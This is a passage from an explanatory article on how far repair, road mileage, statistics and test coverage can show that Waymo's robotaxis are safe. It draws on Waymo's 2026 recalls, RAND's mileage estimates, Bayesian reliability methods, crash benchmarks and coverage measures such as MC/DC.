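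Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and installed new software on them between June 16 and June 29. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered a closure. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, but Barmann reported at the end of July that the cars were only then about to return to Bay Area freeways.

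The failure happened again that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that police use to slow traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

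California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and complained that the incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that they had been available in five of its 13 operating areas.

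On November 19 Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

It isn't clear why the June repair didn't hold. It may have been too narrow, a later software release may have undone part of it, or the autumn incidents may have had a new cause. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Each explanation would call for a different fix, so the long wait for a remedy may be a good sign. Waymo diagnosed the May incidents and began installing an update within a month, but that update evidently wasn't enough.

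The dates also show a weakness in the simple model of repair, in which a developer removes each fault after one failure. Waymo's documents list 24 closed-lane incidents in 2026, and 15 of them happened on three days. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure before anyone can intervene.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the problem as a failure to stop when an officer tells the car to. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6.

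Here, as at school buses, a car has to keep obeying an instruction to stop until someone lifts it. The two failures may have unrelated causes in the code. But if Waymo had tested all situations of this kind after the first school-bus cases, it might have found the problem with officers before the collision.

### A repair that seems to have lasted

The outcome was better after a Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars, corrected the software's estimate of the damage from hitting a pole, and added the alley's road edge to its maps. The software change applied to poles in general, while the map change fixed only that alley.

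Waymo had driven about 22 million driverless miles by the middle of 2024, and drove another 249 million in the next two years. If the fault had kept causing one pole crash every 22 million miles, there would have been about 11 more. Waymo must report crashes that cause damage, so they would have been hard to miss, and none of its recalls over buses, floods, freeways or police officers involved a pole. A single crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the record is consistent with a lasting repair.

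The pole fault was also easier to repair than the freeway fault. A car should almost never hit a pole, so the correct rule has few exceptions. But a driver may have to cross a line of cones when a police officer waves traffic through, so software that never crossed one would cause other failures.

### Restarting the mileage count

Koopman's criticism of fly-fix-fly applies even when a particular repair works. He argues that a developer relying on road testing alone has to restart the mileage count after every change, because the earlier miles were driven with the old version. The school-bus regression supports his argument, since no number of buses passed correctly before August 2025 could have revealed a behavior that Waymo's release that month created.

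Taken literally, this rule makes road testing nearly useless for a system that changes often, because faster repairs leave a company with less evidence about each version. At 4 million miles a week, a version that stays in service for eight weeks covers 32 million miles, about a third of the average distance human drivers cover for each death they cause.

Restarting the mile count from zero is often too strict, since most updates don't change most of the car's behavior. A company that corrects one map hasn't lost all its evidence about how the car brakes. But to keep counting the old miles, it needs a reason to believe the change had no effect elsewhere, and the miles themselves can't provide one. Such a reason is especially hard to find for a retrained network, because every weight may have changed.

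Regressions matter more as a system improves. Suppose a repair removes a fault that causes failures at rate r, but has a probability b of introducing a new fault that causes them at rate g. The expected failure rate then changes by −r + bg, so the repair helps at first only if r is greater than bg. Early repairs easily meet this condition because they remove faults that cause failures every few thousand miles. Later, a repair might remove a fault that causes one failure per 100 million miles. A 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure per million miles would then cancel the whole benefit.

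If a repair introduces a frequent new fault, engineers soon notice it, and once they remove it the original repair is a gain again. Rare new faults do more lasting damage. If a repair replaces a one-in-100-million fault with another that is equally rare, the fleet may drive for years before anyone finds out that nothing has improved.

### How developers guard against failed repairs

The usual defense is a regression suite, a collection of past failures that the developer reruns in simulation before each release. If the suite catches nine in ten regressions, b in the formula above falls to a tenth of its value. The suite works better against old failures that return, because the developer already has tests for them, than against new ones, and Waymo's pre-release checks did not stop the August 2025 version.

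Staged release adds some protection by giving a new version to a few cars first, but a small trial can easily miss a fault like the school-bus one. Waymo first released the August version almost a month before it was in wide use, and the first known school-bus event came after it was in wide use. The whole fleet received 12 citations for this fault in 51 days. If 5 percent of the cars had tried the new version for four weeks, they would have received, on average, about a third of a citation, with a 72 percent chance of none. Monitoring that also catches violations that drew no citation, as Waymo's did on September 22, makes a trial more likely to reveal the fault.

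Companies can also stop driving in the conditions that cause a failure until they have a fix. Waymo did this in April 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall. The recall of about 3,800 robotaxis followed in May, according to Carrier Management (2026), while Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the cars are meant to work, is the most dependable remedy. It makes the cars safer but doesn't improve how well they drive.

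Waymo presents recalls as a normal part of its safety process. It described the two in November as standard steps, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer Mauricio Peña cited a low rate of pedestrian injuries in a statement to The Robot Report and promised to keep "making necessary fixes".

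This is a reasonable defense of recalls in general. Waymo had finished the school-bus and police-officer updates before it filed those recalls, so a long list of recalls may partly show that the company looks for problems and reports them. A fleet can also have fewer crashes than human drivers while still breaking rules that most people follow. But the defense depends on the fixes working, and for closed lanes and school buses, the same kind of failure continued after Waymo declared the fix complete.

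California's DMV will lift its restriction on Waymo's freeway driving when the company demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. The failure was common enough that evidence of a repair could come quickly. The 11 autumn incidents fell on at most nine days out of 40, so if nothing had changed, there would be about a 1 percent chance of three weeks of ordinary service without an incident. However, the order also bars Waymo from testing on the state's freeways, so the evidence will have to come from simulation, test tracks or other states. A period without incidents is also convincing only if the cars encounter enough closures. The recall documents list no incidents in August or September, and if there really were none, the June repair would have passed the same three-week test.

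## How many miles show that a driver is better than people

Three weeks without a closed-lane incident would be informative because Waymo's cars had been entering closed lanes about twice a week that autumn. Deaths are far rarer, at roughly one for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so a fleet can go years without one and still be no safer than American drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet's crashes kill people at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). If nobody has died and that chance is below 5 percent, an observer can reject the rate r with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or 2.996, so n is about 3/r. Equivalently, after n miles with no events, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

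*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the policy research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer needs about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50 percent confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles are enough, while 99 percent confidence requires more than 420 million.

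Good cars can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. One death during the test is therefore weak evidence that the car is worse than people, but it raises the distance needed to show that the car is better to 435 million miles.

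### Small improvements take billions of miles

Showing that a car is somewhat better than people takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and reported injuries, all at 95 percent confidence, are as follows.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
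| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20 percent better than people | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80 percent chance of showing that the car is better than people if it really is 20 percent better. Accepting a 50 percent chance cuts the 11 billion miles to 5 billion. The distances are long because the two death counts being compared are similar. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the better car about 99. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to be convincing. For a car only 5 percent better than people, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about a thousand years at 4 million miles a week.

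The human death rate would change over that time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods.

Derek Jones, a software engineer, called RAND's estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly" in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, answered that RAND was asking whether a developer could prove its cars safe before they were allowed on the road in large numbers. Jones is right that a large fleet can collect the miles, but the public would be exposed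 to the risk before the test could rule it out.

A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show than a small one. If a car's death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, there would be an 87 percent chance of showing that it is safer than people within about 580 million miles, using a test that allows up to two deaths. Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027 at its mid-2026 pace. RAND's estimate of billions of miles applies mainly to a car that is about as safe as a person.

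### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Matching the safety of human drivers is a fairly modest goal by the standards of safety engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. Shladover estimates that people have a fatal crash about every 3.6 million hours of driving, which is nearly three times that rate.

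The safety requirement most often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this requirement isn't absurd. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Waymo's whole fleet, averaging 25 miles an hour, would take about 360 years to drive that many hours.

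Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must therefore first see a billion hours without one. A thousand hours of testing can support a claim of a million hours only for someone who already believed that claim before the test.

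Repairing faults during the test doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which engineers removed faults from six programs one at a time, and assumed that each program's failure probability would keep falling by a constant percentage with each repair. One program would have needed 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing, because a fault that is almost rare enough to tolerate takes almost as long to appear as one that is. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

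Littlewood and Strigini give a more modest example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. This corresponds to *a* being just under 0.5 in the power law used earlier for rare faults.

The limit these arguments set depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers credit them with numerical limits they never proposed. They write that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993, but that the main limit then becomes doubt about whether the simulator and its pass mark are right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that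 engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### What prior confidence is worth in miles

RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In practice, a developer has reasons to expect the car to be safe before it drives anywhere, such as simulated tests or a simple backup system that engineers have checked thoroughly. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to self-driving cars, is a way to account for such reasons without overstating them.

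An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when failures are very rare, the unjustified parts can determine the answer. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the car.

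If nobody has died, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ, the car only just meets its goal, and its death rate is exactly ε. Otherwise its death rate is just above p, the rate that the developer hopes to rule out, because such a car is bad enough to matter but as hard as possible to expose. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

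In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by 19/9, or 2.11. That takes about 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs 273 million miles, almost the same as the rule of three gives. One who starts with 10 percent needs 476 million.

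The saving comes entirely from starting with 90 percent confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than people. Justifying that confidence before the car has driven on a public road takes very good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come partly from the record of similar systems that engineers had checked in a similar way, but few such records exist for driverless cars. The method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however far it drives.

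By the same theorem, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The death changes the worst case because the assessor never specified how far below the goal the car's death rate might be. If the good version of the car were almost perfect, a death would be nearly impossible for it, so the death would be strong evidence for the bad version. An assessor who could justify more detailed beliefs would need fewer miles.

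All these calculations also assume that each mile is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, since a sudden change in conditions can cause a run of mistakes. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may become less confident after a long run of successes, because the successes may just mean that the conditions that cause failures haven't come up yet. The closed-lane incidents happened in clusters, which shows that this concern applies to robotaxis.

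### Changing the software during the count

In the mailing-list thread, the systems engineer Les Chambers agrees with Koopman that every software change restarts the count of miles. Zhao and colleagues propose a less drastic approach. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence. The assessor now states a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

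If that probability is 100 percent, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. At 99 percent, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, far more than the 69 million that the first version needed from scratch. The first version needed fewer because the assessor was already 90 percent confident that it met the goal. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it is worse by an unknown amount.

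Waymo's fleet drives 19 million miles in about five weeks and 170 million in about ten months. A company that updates its software every couple of months could therefore keep a valid claim about deaths if it were 99 percent sure that each update did no harm, but not if it were 80 percent sure. The school-bus regression suggests that 99 percent may be too high even for a careful company.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

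Serious injuries are common enough to measure. Over 271.3 million rider-only miles, Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the human benchmark predicts about 58. That is 95 percent fewer, or 0.01 per million miles compared with 0.21. Waymo's cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury, about 183 compared with 1,024. They had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists.

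The 95 percent reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fleet's underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, which is 85 to 99 percent below the human benchmark of 58. For injury crashes, the interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 percent. Both intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation of the difference, so the benchmark needs examining. Waymo builds it from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, excluding freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by how much its cars drive there.

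Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of these crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be 74 percent. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so any unreported crashes there would make human drivers look safer than they are.

San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the serious crashes that the benchmark predicts, so if the San Francisco benchmark were badly wrong, the overall figure would be too. But the conclusion holds without San Francisco. In the other four areas together, Waymo had one serious crash, while the benchmark predicts about 25. For the whole fleet, chance could explain the difference only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

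The count of three serious crashes could still rise. Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and when it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as unknown. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent instead of 95.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear collisions. Those collisions made up nearly half of the cars' injury crashes. A car that never runs a red light can avoid most intersection crashes, but it has less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

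### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category, so at most three of its crashes can have been fatal. If none were, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes at 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate in 2025. If all three were, the limit would be 2.9. Either way, the record would not prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than the average American driver.

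This comparison is a little harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts a two-car crash once, while Waymo's benchmarks count it once for each vehicle. Counting by vehicle would raise the human rate, and using only the streets where Waymo drives might change it again. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will use them once it has enough miles.

The fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that deaths have fallen too, since the crashes that kill people are mostly similar to the ones that seriously injure them. If the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for people, deaths would also be down by about 95 percent. But Waymo's share could be higher if its cars avoid ordinary collisions very well and occasionally make an extreme mistake, such as driving at speed into a road crew. A few hundred million miles can't rule that out. Waymo also cites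 reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, but whether simulation can estimate such rare events is a separate question.

People disagree about how much proof to wait for. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) describes two arguments that draw on medicine. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* compared driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. A co-author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence* replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial that led to so many deaths and injuries. But a drug trial compares deaths among treated and untreated patients, and is stopped if the treated patients do worse. By that standard, the evidence on serious injuries favors the cars, and the evidence on deaths alone is inconclusive.

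### Objections to the comparison

**Waymo analyzed its own safety record.** Zipper's Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argued that we don't know whether they are. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile was about a tenth of the human rate, but conceded that the analysis would be more credible if someone other than Waymo had done it. Waymo answers that anyone can download its crash list and mileage, and that its methods have passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, applied these methods to its first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

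In July 2026, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, compared Waymo with human drivers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 76 percent.

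However, the cities do not match Waymo's own figures. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives IIHS's results for three of the cities.

| Area | Fewer crashes, IIHS | Fewer injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76 percent | 71 percent |
| Los Angeles | 71 percent | 65 percent |
| San Francisco | 35 percent | 90 percent |

The Waymo and IIHS results agree well for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but San Francisco has Waymo's best result and the weakest of IIHS's three. The two studies probably count different crashes, since IIHS's rate for Waymo is nearly twice Waymo's own rate of injury crashes. If injury crashes in San Francisco were down by only 35 percent, human drivers there would have about one per million miles, half the rate in Phoenix, which is hard to believe for a dense city. Still, a gap this wide shows how much the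 choice of benchmark matters. Austin may be another weak spot, judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

The comparison also covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too little on freeways to compare crash rates there and will do so when it can. Until then, its record is no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways, where they kept entering closed lanes.

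Another objection is that the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' versions of features such as automatic braking. Much of the total does come from recent software, because the fleet drove 37 percent of the miles in the first half of 2026. For serious injuries, Waymo could even restart the count with each version. If a version drove 32 million miles in eight weeks without a serious crash, where people would have had about seven, Waymo could be 95 percent confident that its serious crash rate was at least 55 percent lower than people's. Eight weeks of driving would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

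Critics also ask whether the cars really drive themselves if people can help them remotely. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its remote assistance program in line with industry practice. Remote help doesn't affect the crash count, but it means the record measures the cars and the staff together. If the fleet grew faster than the staff, or the assistants got worse at their job, the old record would no longer apply.

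The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. The death statistics gave a rough bound of a factor of three. If that bound also holds for serious injuries, careful drivers would have had at least 19 serious crashes over Waymo's distance, still more than twice the 8.8 at the top of Waymo's interval. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars changes the result little. A 25-million-mile study that Waymo cites, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than for recent models.

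Professional drivers might be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says no public data on taxis and ride-hailing cover the same kinds of crash. Miller (2026) rejects a 2026 report's claim that Waymo's cars would be more dangerous than New York's for-hire fleet.

### Other fleets

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company whose record outsiders can check in this way. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drove or whether a person was at the wheel. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates can't be known.

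Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles would be nearly enough for RAND's test for a 20 percent reduction in deaths. But the crash rate over those miles reflects the software and an attentive owner together, and the owner may have prevented crashes that the software would have had on its own. NHTSA's reporting rules don't cover Chinese robotaxi fleets such as Baidu's, so the agency's database can't supply their crash data.

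### Failures that never become crashes

Even a perfect crash comparison would miss many failures. Waymo's crash rate doesn't include times when a car drives into a closed lane and out again without touching anything, or passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing. To match the police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide.

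A few incidents without a collision are weak evidence that a type of failure is harmless. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. If each had the same chance of ending in a collision, that chance could still be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To measure how often such failures happen, outsiders would need to know how many lane closures and stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they handled wrongly. But the data files that Waymo publishes with its safety comparison cover only crashes and miles.

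## Test coverage

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of code paths, conditions or situations that tests have exercised. A developer who relies on repair learns of a fault only when it causes a failure, but a coverage record also shows what remains untested before anything goes wrong there. For example, if Waymo published which kinds of lane closure its cars had encountered, outsiders could also see which kinds they had not.

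Looking for gaps in test coverage can save a lot of driving. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles takes about that many miles to encounter on the road, but an engineer who notices that the tests have never included it can set it up in simulation or on a test track. However, the record will show that the situation is missing only if someone has already thought of it.

### Coverage of code

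The oldest measures apply to ordinary program code. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that the tests run. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires the tests to produce both a yes and a no for every yes-or-no decision in the program. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

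Four tests are enough to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and it is either close or closing fast". In test 2, the object ahead is harmless, such as a drifting plastic bag.

| Test | Obstacle | Close | Closing fast | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
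| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage, because it runs the only instruction, which is to brake. Tests 1 and 3 together give full branch coverage, but a program that left out "closing fast" would pass both and fail test 4. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is an obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in whether it is close, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether it is closing fast, so each condition has changed the result by itself.

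Trying every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and 2^n tests for every combination. With ten conditions, those numbers are 11 and 1,024.

The shorter set can miss a dangerous bug. Suppose the programmer writes "close or closing fast, but not both". The program passes all four tests but fails to brake for an obstacle that is close and closing fast, which is the most dangerous of the eight combinations.

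Even all eight tests can miss a wrong number. Suppose the specification defines "close" as within 30 meters, but the programmer types 20. If the tests place close objects at 10 meters and distant ones at 100, the program will pass them all. On the road, it won't brake for an obstacle 25 meters away that the car is approaching slowly. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* recommends testing just below, at and just above any such limit. Here, a test at 29 meters would expose the mistake. But if the specification itself sets the limit at 20 meters when the safe distance is 30, tests at 19, 20 and 21 meters will all pass.

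Aviation regulators approve airborne software under DO-178C, which requires MC/DC for Level A software, the software an aircraft needs for continued safe flight and landing. Less critical software needs only branch or statement coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains how the previous edition, DO-178B, used these measures. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check which code the tests ran. Tests written from the code could not reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. If the requirements-based tests don't run some of the code, that code may do something the requirements don't call for.

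Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called this coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Coverage of driving situations

A test drive on a sunny afternoon could run nearly every line of a car's code without passing a school bus, so developers of self-driving cars also measure how well their tests cover different situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable situation, so its first requirement is that the tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

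Engineers start with a description in words, such as "another car cuts in". They turn it into parameters with ranges, such as the other car's speed and the gap it leaves, and then choose exact values for each test. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes how the PEGASUS project organized these parameters into six layers, including road geometry and weather.

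To measure coverage, engineers divide each parameter's range into bins and count the bins their tests reach. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses five parameters, and its more than 1,000 simulated scenarios covered all eight bins for one of them, the angle of approach. If all five parameters had eight bins, there would be 32,768 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios could cover only about 3 percent of them.

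Developers can compromise by covering every combination of two or three parameters. A single scenario tests many pairs at once, so a well-chosen set, called a covering array, can be surprisingly small. These are the smallest possible sets for five parameters with eight bins each.

| What the tests must include | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 8 |
| Every combination of two parameters' values | 64 |
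| Every combination of three parameters' values | 512 |
| Every combination of all five | 32,768 |

Mühlenstädt and Bause write that developers usually measure coverage of one, two or three factors at a time. *WM-Cov* (2026) includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the setting and what the vehicles do. Waymo's school-bus failure fits this description, since neither the stopped bus nor the feature for keeping out of a bus's way was a problem alone.

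Some failures require more than two conditions at once. A Cruise robotaxi hit a fire truck that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. Testing every pair of conditions might never put an emergency vehicle, a red light and the wrong side of the road in the same scenario. Testing every set of three would, as long as all three were on the list of conditions. But one test per combination can still miss a fault that appears only at certain speeds within a bin, just as the tests at 10 and 100 meters missed the wrong braking distance.

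### Generating variants and recording the gaps

Chip designers faced the same explosion of combinations and developed coverage-driven verification to deal with it. Yoav Hollander, who verified electronic systems before founding the testing company Foretellix, describes in a presentation how developers use the method for self-driving. Hollander (2025) says in *Spec bugs* that it is now the main technique for testing self-driving systems.

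Engineers write a general scenario and list the ways it can vary, including road layout, weather, the behavior of other drivers, and faults such as a burst tire or a failed camera. A program then generates many variants and runs them in simulation. Automatic checkers look for collisions, broken traffic rules and near misses. The program also records which combinations of conditions actually occurred in each run, and can do the same with logs from real driving.

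On a typical Monday, the engineers look through the weekend's runs for areas the tests have barely covered. They adjust the scenarios to reach those areas and run the tests again. If many of the failures happen at junctions, they give junctions more weight. If the company plans to expand to Japan, they add driving on the left.

Recording the gaps matters because random generation wastes runs on combinations already tested. If a program picked among the 32,768 combinations at random, it would have missed about 37 percent of them after 32,768 runs. An engineer who can see the gaps can aim the next runs at them. Developers can also use a program to search for failures.

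Hollander also recommends testing just outside the operational design domain. A car that isn't meant to drive in snow still needs to do something sensible when it starts snowing. He sees verification as reducing risk as quickly as possible with limited resources, and says it is never complete.

Coverage has an advantage over road mileage because the developer can rerun the same scenarios on each new version of the software. However, a coverage percentage doesn't give a failure rate. A test set could cover 99 percent of combinations and leave out the one that cars encounter most often. To estimate failures per mile, the developer also needs to know how common each combination is on the road and whether the simulator reproduces it accurately.

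### What ISO 21448 requires for unknown situations

ISO 21448 is an international standard for dangers that arise even when no part of the car has broken. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specifications or performance. The car that mistook a long bus for a 40-foot one had this kind of problem.

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe is sufficiently low. For unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO (2022) calls for validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk. The standard also covers monitoring once the cars are in use. ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition in July 2026.

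Scenario coverage helps with known scenarios, but it cannot directly measure unknown ones because they are not on the list. Developers can look for them with random tests, and another standard, ISO 34502, includes guidance on doing so (ISO, 2022). They can also drive and count the unexpected situations they encounter. By the rule of three, showing that new kinds of hazardous situation arise less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without encountering one. Evaluating unknown scenarios this way therefore still requires the high mileage that scenario coverage was supposed to reduce.

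Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that simulation and controlled tests can show how a system responds to known triggers of failure but are less suited to unknown ones. He concluded that some testing in real vehicles will always be necessary. He suggested estimating the failure rate from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. That estimate depends on assumptions about how near misses relate to crashes, which the developer has to support with other evidence.

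### Why neural networks need different measures

Code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network's behavior depends on its weights, while the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same way for nearly every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks for driving, image recognition and malware detection, and found that a single random input ran all the code in most of them.

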